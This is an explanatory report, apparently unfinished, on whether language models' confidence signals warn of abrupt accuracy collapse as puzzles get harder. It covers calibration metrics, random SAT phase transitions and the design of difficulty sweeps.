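# Do Language Models' Confidence Signals Warn of Abrupt Reasoning Failure as Problems Get Harder?

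## The question and the measures it uses

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave language models the puzzle with increasing numbers of disks and analysed 25 attempts at each size. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk version almost every time but almost always failed from about eight disks on.

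Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran here as a reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, trying alternatives and going back to correct mistakes. The reasoning it writes out before the answer is called its chain of thought.

Newer models have the same trouble when tasks are hard enough. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) reports abrupt drops in performance across nine kinds of puzzle. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026), Sol 5.6 got 10 out of 10 right on a shallow logic-circuit task and Opus 4.8 got 6 out of 10, but each got only 3 out of 100 right on a deep one. Both stayed near-perfect when they could write and run code.

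Someone who relies on such a model would want a warning before its accuracy drops, but often even the failed answer contains no sign that it is wrong. *BeyondBench* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning problems, reproduces an attempt by the small model Qwen3-4B at the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi. The first 22 moves are legal. Move 23 puts disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3, and about 40 more invalid moves follow. The answer stops at line 63, though seven disks need 127 moves, and ends with the claim that all the disks are on the last peg.

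A difficulty sweep is a set of generated problems of one kind, in levels of increasing difficulty, given to the same model. The control parameter is the number that changes from level to level, here the disk count. An accuracy collapse is a fall from high accuracy to near zero, or to chance, over a narrow range of the control parameter. The collapse point is the level at which the model's fitted accuracy is halfway between its easy-level value and its floor. A confidence signal is any measurement of a model that researchers use to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. The question is whether any confidence signal changes at levels easier than the collapse point, while the model is still solving the problems.

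### Three senses of "anticipate"

A confidence signal can predict failure across difficulty levels, before a single attempt, or during an attempt. Published results tend to concern one of these cases, and readers can easily assume that the results also hold for the other two.

In this report, "advance warning" refers only to a change in a confidence signal that occurs at an easier level than the collapse in accuracy and improves the forecast of that collapse. For example, a model might solve every six-disk puzzle but have lower confidence on six disks than on four. Someone tracking its confidence could then forecast trouble at eight disks.

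Before an attempt, the signal is a forecast of whether the model will solve a particular problem. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for their probability of success on each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and separately had them do the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could do from those they could not. The researchers had to set the reasoning budget to zero for this experiment, because a reasoning model can solve the entire task in its hidden chain of thought before it reports a probability, which is then no longer a forecast.

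A signal can warn of failure during an attempt by changing before the error occurs. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) studied responses that repeat themselves in a loop until they hit the length limit. On two of three models, small classifiers trained on the models' internal activity usually raised their first alarm before the loop began, at a median of 137 to 232 tokens ahead (a token is a word or a piece of one). On the third model, the alarms mostly came after the loop had started.

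A loop is an unusual failure because the token where it starts is easy to see. For ordinary wrong answers, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, tracked the model's uncertainty along the chain of thought. For some pairings of model and test, uncertainty in an early stretch of the text separated failures from successes better than uncertainty over the whole text, while other pairings needed the whole text. But they labelled only the final answer as right or wrong, so an early signal in their data may still have come after the mistake.

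A confidence signal that predicts success on single problems may not warn of failure at the next level. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence on every puzzle up to seven disks and 20% on every puzzle from eight disks up, and its accuracy also drops at eight. Its forecasts before each attempt are excellent, but a user working at seven disks gets no warning because confidence drops at the same level as accuracy. Confidence might instead fall from 95% to 80% to 65% over three levels that the model solves completely, with the same value for every problem in a level. That decline would be a very good warning of failure at higher levels, even though the signal could not sort the problems within a level.

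Alarms during an attempt have a simpler limitation. A monitor that fires 200 tokens before an error can save the rest of that attempt, but it needs an attempt that is going wrong, and there are hardly any of those on problems just easier than the ones where accuracy collapses. The monitor could raise no alarms on puzzles with up to seven disks and then fire on every eight-disk puzzle, so the user would learn of the collapse only after reaching it.

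### Kinds of confidence signal

Researchers measure a model's confidence in four main ways. Stated confidence is the probability of success that the model reports when asked. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), for instance, models chose one of ten bands from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". Token probabilities are the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token, and token entropy measures how spread out they are. Hidden states are the model's internal activations, on which researchers can train a small classifier, or probe, to predict whether the answer will be right. The fourth measure is disagreement between repeated answers to the same question. Semantic entropy groups answers with the same meaning and measures how spread out they are across the groups.

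These signals can diverge. Thoria and colleagues point out that a model that settles early on a wrong approach may give the same wrong answer every time, in which case disagreement is low when a warning would be useful.

The signals also differ in how well they track difficulty. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, rated competition mathematics problems by the share of other models that failed them, then kept only the problems that the model under study had answered correctly. Disagreement between the model's answers to reworded versions of a problem still rose with difficulty, with average rank correlations of 0.42 and 0.55 on two problem sets, compared with only 0.15 and 0.13 for average token entropy. This is encouraging because an advance warning requires a signal that changes while the answers are still right. But it doesn't show that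 the signal can warn of a collapse, since the problems were a mixed collection with no control parameter and no collapse to forecast.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports evidence in the other direction. In its task, a model must pick the right puzzle piece from a board. As the other pieces grew more similar to the target, accuracy fell by 12 to 25 points per step, but entropy hardly rose because the model's probabilities stayed concentrated on one piece, which was now the wrong one.

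### Scoring a signal on ten answers

Suppose a model gives ten answers to Tower of Hanoi puzzles and states a confidence with each. The numbers are invented.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 85% | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 75% | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and the share of answers that are right. About 95% of the answers given with 95% confidence should be right, but here only 75% are. Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy. The model's average confidence is 87% and its accuracy is 40%, so it is overconfident by 47 percentage points.

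Expected calibration error (ECE) is computed by sorting answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and taking the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The gaps here are 0.20, 0.60 and 0.75, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.47. This equals the overconfidence because average confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin.

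The Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over all answers, where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A right answer at 95% confidence adds 0.0025 to the total, and a wrong one adds 0.9025. The ten answers add up to 4.225, which gives a score of 0.42. A constant confidence of 50% would have scored 0.25. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a baseline of random guessing on four-option questions with a stated confidence of 25%, which scores 0.1875 on average. Five of the fifteen frontier models tested did worse than that.

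AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the confidence values. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. For example, four correct and six wrong answers make 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. If the correct answer has higher confidence in 17 pairs, the two tie in 6, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 1, the AUROC is (17 + 6 × 0.5) / 24 = 0.83.

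So this model ranks its answers well, but its confidences are far too high. Subtracting 47 points from every confidence gives 48%, 38% and 28%. The average confidence then matches the accuracy and the Brier score falls to 0.20, but the AUROC stays at 0.83. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) states more generally that raising all confidences by an equal amount does not change AUROC. The ECE of the lowered confidences is 0.22 with ten bins and zero with one, so it helps to know how many bins a study used.

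Conversely, a signal can be well calibrated on average and still fail to separate successes from failures, as *CALIBER* (2026) notes. A model that assigned 40% confidence to all ten answers, four of them correct, would have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

Real models do show good ranking with bad calibration. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested Microsoft-Decision-1 on medical questions and reported an AUROC of 0.811 and an ECE of 0.331. The small models in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) stated the highest possible confidence for most inputs, in one case for 97% of them. Their AUROCs still ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, but all of the ranking came from the few remaining answers, so a user could do very little with such a signal.

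### The same measures along a sweep

Suppose the rows of the table are three sizes of puzzle, with five disks in the top row, then seven, then nine. Confidence is the same for every attempt at a given size, so the 6 pairs that share a size are ties, and the AUROC within each size is 0.5. The ranking comes from the 18 pairs of different sizes, and the right answer has the higher confidence in 17 of them. An AUROC of 0.83 for the whole table therefore shows that the model's confidence is lower on bigger puzzles, but gives no evidence that the model can tell a good attempt from a bad one.

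Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula for pooled AUROC: AUROC = λ × (AUROC within problems) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between problems), where λ is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer that come from the same problem. With one attempt per problem, λ is zero, and differences in difficulty alone could produce any score. Bulut reconstructed a published method that predicts success from the first few tokens of a response. It scored 0.849 over all problems but 0.496, about chance, within problems. The scores of the token signals in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) dropped less. One signal scored 0.801 on pairs from different questions and 0.583 on pairs from the same question.

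When *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared only attempts at questions of equal measured difficulty, stated confidence still reached an average AUROC of 0.74 across nine benchmarks and four models, so difficulty alone does not explain its predictive power.

A signal that follows difficulty is useful for advance warning only if it moves early enough, and the one in the table moves too late. By the time confidence has fallen from 95% to 85%, accuracy has already fallen from 75% to 25%. AUROC does not capture this delay because it ignores order along the sweep. De Negri and colleagues found the same problem within single responses, where a rule that fired only when a response had reached the length limit got an almost perfect AUROC, even though it fired too late to give any warning.

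Calibration error can also mislead because it can change with accuracy even when confidence stays the same. If a model says 90% at every level while its accuracy falls from 90% to zero, its ECE climbs from 0 to 0.90 and its Brier score from 0.09 to 0.81. A plot of calibration error against disk count would rise sharply at the collapse, but the rise would reflect only the fall in accuracy.

All of these scores also need an answer key, and AUROC needs both right and wrong answers. The rheumatology study reported AUROC only where a model had at least five of each. A warning would have to appear on the easy levels of a sweep, but a model may make no mistakes there, which leaves AUROC undefined within those levels. Researchers can then only track the signal's value from level to level and use a statistical test to determine whether it changes before accuracy does.

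## Why random problems turn hard at a threshold

A model may fail at the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi because the problem is harder, or only because it made a slip somewhere in a much longer answer. Random satisfiability problems avoid this ambiguity, because they can go from easy to hard and back to easy while the answer stays the same length. Physicists and mathematicians have also spent more than thirty years working out where the hard ones occur.

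### Clauses and assignments

In a satisfiability problem, the task is to set some true-or-false variables so that every condition on a list holds. Each condition is a clause, which joins a few variables with "or" and may negate some of them. A literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause holds if at least one of its literals is true. Here is a formula with four variables and four clauses:

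1. a or b or c
2. not-a or b or d
3. not-b or not-c or d
4. not-a or not-b or not-d

Four variables have 2⁴ = 16 possible assignments. Clause 1 fails only when a, b and c are all false, and d can then take either value, so the clause rules out two assignments. Each of the other clauses also rules out two, and no assignment breaks more than one clause, so 8 of the 16 remain. These eight are the formula's solutions. A formula with at least one solution is called satisfiable.

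A standard way to find a solution is DPLL, a backtracking method named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. It guesses the value of one variable and works out what follows. If it sets a to true, clause 1 holds, clause 2 shrinks to "b or d", and clause 4 shrinks to "not-b or not-d". If it then sets b to true, clause 4 forces d to be false, and clause 3 then forces c to be false. All four clauses hold after two guesses. If the forced values had contradicted each other, DPLL would have gone back and tried the opposite value for its latest guess.

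In random 3-SAT, a computer generates each clause by picking three different variables at random and negating each with probability one half. With 20 variables, there are 1,140 ways to pick three of them and 8 ways to place the negations, which makes 9,120 possible clauses. The clause density is the number of clauses m divided by the number of variables n, so 85 clauses on 20 variables give a density of 4.25. Random k-SAT is the same, but with k literals in each clause.

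### The drop and the peak

An added clause can only remove solutions, so the share of satisfiable formulas falls as the density rises. Among large formulas, it falls abruptly from nearly 100% to nearly zero at about 4.267 clauses per variable. With 10,000 variables, almost every formula with 40,000 clauses has a solution, but almost none with 45,000 clauses does.

As clause density increases, the time needed to solve random 3-SAT formulas rises and then falls, a pattern known as easy-hard-easy. *Degrees of Freedom for Critical Random 2-SAT* (2025) reproduces a plot of DPLL's median solving time on 10,000 random 3-SAT formulas against clause density. *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF* describes such curves as very low below the threshold, rising sharply at it and declining quickly above it.

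Difficulty depends on how soon a wrong guess leads to a contradiction. At a density of 2, there are so many solutions that most guesses are fine. At a density of 10, almost any series of guesses soon leads to a contradiction, so a short search can show that no solution exists. Near 4.267, the solver can make many guesses before it finds a contradiction. If contradictions appear after 5 guesses, there are at most 2⁵ = 32 combinations to check, but if they appear after 20, there can be about a million. The scarcity of solutions doesn't fully explain the difficulty, because the effort required by some search methods peaks even among problems with the same number of solutions.

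Problems past the peak are easier than those at it, but even at densities above 5.6, DPLL and similar methods need time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Asymptotically faster algorithms have existed since October 2026, but Majdoddin (2026) calculates in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* that, at a density of one, one of them overtakes the best older methods for counting solutions only from about 2⁴²⁰ clauses.

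Experiments in the early 1990s made the pattern widely known. Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor (1991), in *Where the Really Hard Problems Are*, varied how tightly constrained problems were, for example by adding connections to a graph that a program had to colour. They found that for many types of problem, the hard instances occur at the boundary between two phases, such as mostly solvable and mostly unsolvable.

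Researchers in artificial intelligence disagreed at the time about how much the theoretical hardness of satisfiability mattered in practice. Worst-case theory suggested that solving times should explode, yet random formulas were often easy. *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (Mitchell, Selman and Levesque, 1992) showed that the difficulty of random formulas depends on how they are generated. Tests of a DPLL-type solver on random 3-SAT formulas showed the easy-hard-easy pattern, with difficulty peaking at about 4.3 clauses per variable. A test set with a badly chosen ratio of clauses to variables may therefore contain hardly any difficult problems.

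In a 1994 article in *Science*, Kirkpatrick and Selman treated the drop in satisfiability as a phase transition, like the freezing of water, and analysed it with finite-size scaling, a method from statistical physics.

The typical difficulty at a given density can still be a poor guide to the difficulty of a single formula. Gent and Walsh (1994) described rare formulas in the easy region that are extraordinarily hard. Such formulas barely affect a median over thousands, but a single one could affect the results of a test with 25 problems per level.

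### Why the average number of solutions misplaces the threshold

A short calculation comes close to locating the drop. Take any one assignment. A random clause fails under it only if all three literals come out false, which has probability 1/8. The assignment therefore satisfies m independent clauses with probability (7/8)ᵐ. Since there are 2ⁿ assignments, the expected number of solutions is

2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ.

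For four variables and four clauses this is 9.4, close to the 8 solutions of the formula above.

If α is the clause density, then m = αn and the expected number of solutions is (2 × (7/8)^α)ⁿ. The quantity in brackets is greater than 1 when α is below ln 2 / ln(8/7) ≈ 5.19, so the expected number grows exponentially with n below that density and shrinks towards zero above it. The probability that a formula has any solution is at most the expected number of solutions, so nearly all large formulas with α above 5.19 are unsatisfiable.

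But the calculation does not guarantee solutions below 5.19. At a density of 4.5, well above the threshold, the expected number of solutions for a formula with 1,000 variables is about 10⁴⁰, although almost no such formula has a solution. The average is so high because a few formulas have an enormous number of solutions. For example, if 999 formulas have no solutions and one has ten million, the average is 10,000.

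A random formula tends to have either no solutions or a great many, because each solution contains some variables that can be flipped without breaking a clause. Suppose that an assignment satisfies a random formula with 4.267 clauses per variable. In each clause, the three literals then have one of seven equally likely patterns of true and false, and in three of the seven only one literal is true. Such a clause depends on that literal's variable, because flipping it would break the clause. There are about 4.267 × 3/7 ≈ 1.83 of these clauses per variable. The variables they depend on are distributed at random, so about e^(−1.83), or 16%, of the variables have no clause depending on them. In a formula with 100 variables, about 16 could therefore each be flipped on their own to give another solution.

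The same caution applies to small formulas. For 20 variables and 85 clauses, the expected number of solutions is 2²⁰ × (7/8)⁸⁵ ≈ 12. Some of these formulas have no solution, so the satisfiable ones have more than 12 on average. The overall average alone does not determine what share of the formulas is satisfiable.

### Clusters and frozen variables

Physicists got a better estimate by counting clusters of solutions instead of individual solutions. They treated a formula as a disordered magnet, in which each variable is a spin that points up or down and each violated clause adds one unit of energy. They used the cavity method, which they had developed for such magnets, to calculate how a very large system changes when it gains one more variable and its clauses.

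The four-clause formula illustrates their finding. From any of its eight solutions, one can reach any other by flipping one variable at a time and passing only through solutions. Adding a fifth clause, "a or not-b or c", removes two of the eight. Five of the remaining six are still connected to each other. In the sixth, a and b are true and c and d are false, and flipping any one variable breaks a clause. Reaching the nearest other solution requires flipping both b and d at once. The solutions have split into two clusters, one with five solutions and one with a single solution. In the small cluster, all four variables are frozen, meaning they cannot change within the cluster. Across all six solutions, though, every variable takes both values.

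For large formulas, the cavity method predicts that the set of solutions changes in stages as the density rises. At low density, most solutions belong to one connected region. They then split into exponentially many clusters in n, and at a higher density the largest clusters come to contain most of the solutions (Skenderi, 2025, *A Geometric Perspective on the Difficulties of Learning GNN-based SAT Solvers*). Near the threshold, a few clusters contain most of the solutions (He, Li and Yang, 2026, *Fast almost-uniform sampling of random k-SAT solutions*). Beyond the threshold, no clusters remain.

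Mertens, Mézard and Zecchina used this picture to predict the threshold of 4.267. They estimated how fast the number of clusters grows with n at each density and looked for the density at which this growth rate falls to zero. Each cluster counts once, however many solutions it contains, so a few huge clusters cannot inflate the result the way they inflate the average number of solutions.

Clusters also help explain why search gets harder while solutions still exist. A typical local search starts from a random assignment, picks a violated clause, flips one of its variables and repeats. When most variables can change value freely, it can usually repair one clause without breaking many others. When solutions have many frozen variables, the right value for one variable depends on variables far away in the formula. The search may have set one part of the formula to match one cluster and another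 part to match a different cluster. Each part looks fine on its own, but no small number of flips can reconcile them. A backtracking solver has a related problem. Two of its early guesses may each be compatible with many solutions but never with the same one, and the contradiction may only appear much later.

The evidence for this account is best for long clauses. He and colleagues explain that when k, the number of literals per clause, is large, the best proven search algorithm works up to a density of about 2ᵏ ln k / k, which is also where clusters and frozen variables appear. Solutions exist up to a density of about 2ᵏ ln 2. At k = 20, the first density is only 22% of the second. Several broad families of algorithms provably fail at or before a constant multiple of the lower density, but nobody has proved that every efficient algorithm must. These formulas are approximations for large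 k, so they cannot give the density at which search should stall in 3-SAT.

### What changes in small formulas

The share of satisfiable formulas drops abruptly at a density of 4.267 clauses per variable only when the formulas are very large. In small formulas, the drop is gradual and centered on a different density. With only three variables, for example, every clause uses all three and rules out exactly one of the eight assignments, so a formula is unsatisfiable only if it contains all eight possible clauses. Drawing clauses at random, with repeats allowed, gives a 14% chance of this with 13 clauses, 53% with 20 and 90% with 33. The share of satisfiable formulas therefore falls to one half at a density of about 6.5, and most of the drop is spread over densities from 4 to 11.

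The effect weakens as the number of variables grows, but it does not vanish at the sizes people use in experiments. In early tests on 4-SAT formulas with 25, 50 and 75 variables, the curves came closest to agreeing at 9.76 clauses per variable, while the physics prediction is 9.93. Anyone giving a language model 20-variable formulas should therefore run a solver on them to find the drop, rather than assume it is at 4.267.

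Finite-size scaling uses this gradual sharpening to estimate the threshold for infinitely large formulas. One first plots the share of satisfiable formulas against density, with a separate curve for each n. The curves get steeper as n grows. One then replaces the density α on the horizontal axis with

x = (α − α_c) × n^(1/ν),

where α_c is the threshold and ν describes how fast the drop narrows. The aim is to find values of α_c and ν for which the curves for all sizes lie on top of each other.

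In 2-SAT, where each clause has two literals, α_c is known to be 1 and ν is known to be 3. For 1,000 variables, n^(1/3) is 10, and for 8,000 variables it is 20. A density of 1.10 with 1,000 variables and a density of 1.05 with 8,000 variables therefore both give x = 1, so the share of satisfiable formulas should be about the same, and the drop in that share is half as wide with eight times as many variables. For 3-SAT, Kirkpatrick and Selman had to estimate both α_c and ν from simulations. Such estimates are uncertain because the smallest formulas may not yet follow the scaling rule, and a small change in ν can make up for a small change in α_c.

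### What mathematicians have proved

Simulations and physics arguments did not settle whether the drop has a fixed location. In 1992, Chvátal and Reed proposed the satisfiability conjecture, which states that for every clause size k there is a constant density below which large random formulas are almost always satisfiable and above which they almost never are. They proved it for k = 2.

Friedgut proved in 1999 that the transition is sharp. This means that as n grows, the density at which 90% of formulas are satisfiable and the density at which 10% are satisfiable become arbitrarily close (Vorobyev, 2026, *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*). Friedgut's theorem still allowed the narrow drop to move as n grew. For example, it could be at 4.2 for a million variables, 4.3 for a billion and 4.2 again for a trillion.

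Ding, Sly and Sun (2022), in *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k*, ruled out such wandering for sufficiently long clauses and showed that the threshold is exactly where physicists had predicted. They did not specify the minimum length, but one half of their argument, as written, needs clauses of at least 3,269 literals, far more than 3.

Two proofs in 2026 covered every clause size from three up. The first was by Carenini, who built on Abbe and Montanari's result that the drop's location must converge if the drop narrows fast enough. A width of n/(log n)^(1+δ) clauses is narrow enough, for any δ greater than zero. For more than 25 years the best bound had been of order n/log log n. Carenini (2026), in *The scaling window of random k-SAT*, improved it to n/log n, which is not quite narrow enough. Her second paper then bounded the width by n raised to a power less than 1, which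 settled the conjecture.

*The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (Gamarnik, 2026) is a more readable version of the second proof, which came from an internal OpenAI model. The proof is about the moment when a formula loses its last solution as random clauses are added one at a time. Here a variable is frozen only if it has the same value in every solution of the formula, a stricter condition than being frozen within one cluster. A new clause makes a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable exactly when every variable in the clause is frozen at a value that makes its literal false. If f of the n variables are frozen, the probability of this is (f/2n)ᵏ. In 3-SAT with 1,000 variables, 100 of them frozen, it is (0.05)³, or 1 in 8,000.

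The proof then shows that few variables are frozen in this sense. Averaged over the process, their number is at most of order n^(1/k), so leaving out a single clause usually makes little difference to when the solutions run out. For 3-SAT, the number of clauses at which this happens therefore varies by at most about n^(5/6) from one random formula to another, which is small compared with n. The last step compares a large formula with two smaller ones. The density at which half of the large formulas are satisfiable cannot be much lower than the lower of the two corresponding densities for the smaller formulas. Since this density also has an upper bound, it must converge as n grows.

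Neither proof gives the location of the threshold. The value of 4.267 for 3-SAT is still a prediction, but in October 2026 Vorobyev confirmed it from above by proving that random 3-SAT formulas with 4.268 clauses per variable are almost always unsatisfiable. The best earlier upper bound was 4.4898. The method replaces two of the three literals in each clause with biased coin tosses, which leaves a simpler system where each constraint involves one variable. Comparing the two systems gives a lower bound on the number of clauses that any assignment must violate, and at 4.268 this bound is above zero. The proofs by Carenini and OpenAI have settled whether 3-SAT has a fixed threshold, which Vorobyev describes as an open question.

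A month later, Achlioptas and Vorobyev (2026) lowered the bound to 4.26678429403 in *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction*. They also proved that the threshold is at most the physics prediction for every clause size of three or more. The table compares their values for the prediction with the density at which the expected number of solutions stops growing.

| Literals per clause | Expected solutions stop growing | Physics prediction |
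|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.19 | 4.267 |
| 4 | 10.74 | 9.932 |
| 5 | 21.83 | 21.117 |
| 6 | 44.01 | 43.37 |
| 10 | 709.4 | 708.9 |

The simple average is 22% too high for 3-SAT if the prediction is right, but less than 0.1% too high for ten literals.

The lower bound for 3-SAT is much weaker. The best one Vorobyev lists is 3.52, which comes from analysing algorithms that find solutions. The threshold therefore provably exists and lies between 3.52 and 4.2668. Panchenko (2026), in *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula*, gives an exact but complicated formula for it, and notes that nobody has shown this formula to agree with the physics prediction for every clause size. Panchenko also proves that at any fixed density above the threshold, even the best assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses in a large formula, so such a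 formula is many clauses away from having a solution.

### A threshold without hard problems

The share of satisfiable formulas can drop sharply without a peak in solving time, and 2-SAT is the standard example. The clause "a or b" means that if a is false, b must be true, and if b is false, a must be true. Setting one variable can therefore start a chain of forced values. A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when, for some variable, setting it to true forces it to be false and setting it to false forces it to be true. A computer can check this by following the chains, in time proportional to the length of the formula.

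The chains also explain why the threshold is at a density of α = 1. In a random 2-SAT formula, each forced value forces α further values on average. If α is less than 1, the chains soon die out and contradictions are rare. If α is greater than 1, some chains run through a large part of the formula and contradict themselves. The share of satisfiable formulas drops abruptly at the threshold, as it does in 3-SAT, but 2-SAT problems are easy at every density.

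Cheeseman and colleagues suggested in 1991 that phase transitions might help to separate problems with efficient algorithms from those believed to have none. Some of the efficiently solvable problems they examined had no transition, and others had one only at limited problem sizes, which limited the computation needed. But 2-SAT has both an efficient algorithm and a transition that keeps getting sharper as problems grow, so a transition doesn't show that a problem lacks an efficient algorithm. If a model's accuracy on 2-SAT fell at the transition, at a density of 1, the reason could not be an unavoidable rise in the amount of search required.

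## Designing a difficulty sweep for a language model

Language models lose accuracy at the 2-SAT threshold, even though the problems there don't need a long search. In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) tested several models on random formulas and found a dip in 2-SAT accuracy around a density of 1. Only DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, avoided the dip, with almost perfect accuracy at every density.

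Guessing alone could produce such a dip in accuracy. Away from the threshold, the density almost determines whether a formula has a solution, so a model can often guess the answer from the number of clauses. A model that answers "satisfiable" for every short list of clauses and "unsatisfiable" for every long one will be right almost every time at both ends of the sweep and half the time at the threshold, without solving anything. A sweep therefore needs a design in which guessing and solving give different results.

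### Problem family

A suitable family of problems has a generator that can produce any number of new problems, a program that checks the answers, and a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the model under test. Random 3-SAT has all three. Puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi have the first two, but their answers get longer as the puzzles get harder.

2-SAT is a useful control because it is easy at every density. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, built unsatisfiable 2-SAT formulas around a chain of forced values that leads from a literal to its negation and back. Their generator can independently vary the length of the chain, the number of filler clauses that play no part in the contradiction, the order of the clauses and the names of the variables. One Phi reasoning model recognised 95% of these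 formulas as unsatisfiable when they had 5 clauses, 15% when they had 20, and none when they had 50. Since accuracy can collapse on problems that a simple algorithm solves easily, a collapse doesn't prove that the search has become hard.

### Control parameter: density or size

In 3-SAT, one can raise either the density or the number of variables while keeping the other fixed.

| | Density sweep | Size sweep |
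|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 75 variables | density of 4 |
| Varied | density from 3.5 to 5.5 | from 5 to 140 variables |
| Clauses | about 263 to 413 | 20 to 560 |
| Typical search effort | rises, peaks and falls | keeps rising |

Longer formulas can lower accuracy even if the search gets no harder. In a simple model from Utsho and colleagues, an answer satisfies each clause independently with probability p, so it satisfies all m clauses with probability pᵐ. With p = 0.99, that is 67% for 40 clauses, 45% for 80 and 4% for 320.

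In a size sweep, length and search effort rise together, so either could explain a fall in accuracy. A density sweep separates them, because beyond the threshold the formulas keep getting longer while the search gets easier. If accuracy recovers there, length cannot be the main reason for the dip.

The same reasoning applies to confidence signals such as token entropy. If a model's token entropy rises as the density goes from 3.5 to 4.3, the model may be less certain because the problems are harder, or the entropy may simply rise with the length of the prompt. At a density of 5.5, the entropy should be lower than at 4.3 if it follows hardness and higher if it follows length.

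Effort may fall slowly beyond the threshold, because nearly all formulas there are unsatisfiable. A solver can find a solution by luck, but it has to rule out every possibility to establish that there is none. Hazra and colleagues counted the tokens that R1 generated, and the count rose with density and stayed high past the threshold. They explain that R1 tried several strategies before it concluded that a formula had no solution. But R1's output also grew with the length of its input, so the high token count may just reflect longer inputs.

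The other complication is guessing. A model that has learned to answer "unsatisfiable" to long lists may be very confident at high densities, so its uncertainty would fall again for a reason unrelated to search. The sweep needs both satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas at each density to rule this out.

In a sweep over problem size, a signal such as reasoning length can fall while the problems are still getting harder. Shojaee and colleagues found that as puzzles grew, models' reasoning got longer up to a point near the collapse in accuracy and then got shorter, even though the models had plenty of tokens left.

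### Levels

A sweep that tests for advance warning needs several levels that the model solves almost completely, several over which its accuracy falls, and a few harder than those. These levels are hard to choose from the control parameter alone. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *NOLLI*, adjusted the generators of 15 types of puzzle until a reference model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored about 75%, 50% and 25% on the easy, medium and hard levels. In 7 of the 15 types, the hard puzzles were structurally no larger than the easy ones. The order of the levels mostly carried over to other models, with accuracy falling from easy to medium to hard in 85% of the combinations of model and task.

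A small pilot with the model under test can find the useful range in the same way. The levels of the sweep should then be fixed values of the control parameter, because defining them by the model's accuracy would determine the shape of the accuracy curve in advance.

*Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) reports that when problems are written in ordinary sentences, the location and shape of the transition depend on the kinds of sentence used. For these problems, it is therefore even more important to use a solver to find where the share of satisfiable formulas drops.

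Each level should also have the same mix of formula sizes. Hazra and colleagues used formulas with 3 to 10 variables. Because the number of clauses has to be a whole number, formulas with a density of 4.0 could have any of these sizes, but those with a density of 4.1 all had 10 variables and 41 clauses. Neighbouring levels therefore differed in size as well as density.

### Instances per level

If a model's true accuracy at a difficulty level is p and it attempts N independent problems there, the standard error of its measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/N). At an accuracy of 50%, this is 10 percentage points for 25 problems, 5 points for 100 and 2.5 points for 400. About 95% of measurements fall within two standard errors of the true value.

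The easy levels need the most problems, even though the sampling error is smaller when accuracy is near 100%. To claim advance warning, a study must show that confidence fell while accuracy held up, so it must be able to detect a small loss of accuracy. Suppose the true accuracy falls from 98% at one level to 94% at the next. With 100 problems at each level, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 percentage points, and a study could easily miss the fall. With 400, it is 1.4 points. Even a perfect score on 100 problems is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

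Repeated answers to one problem add less information than new problems, because a model that fails a formula once is likely to fail it again. If a model gives s answers to each of N formulas, and two answers to the same formula have a correlation of ρ, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (s − 1)ρ)/s ).

Es-sebbani and colleagues base each percentage they report for a given number of clauses on 60 answers, which come from 10 formulas in six wordings each. At 50% accuracy, 60 independent answers would have a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. If the correlation ρ between answers to the same formula is 0.5, the standard error is 12 points.

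### Answer format and checker

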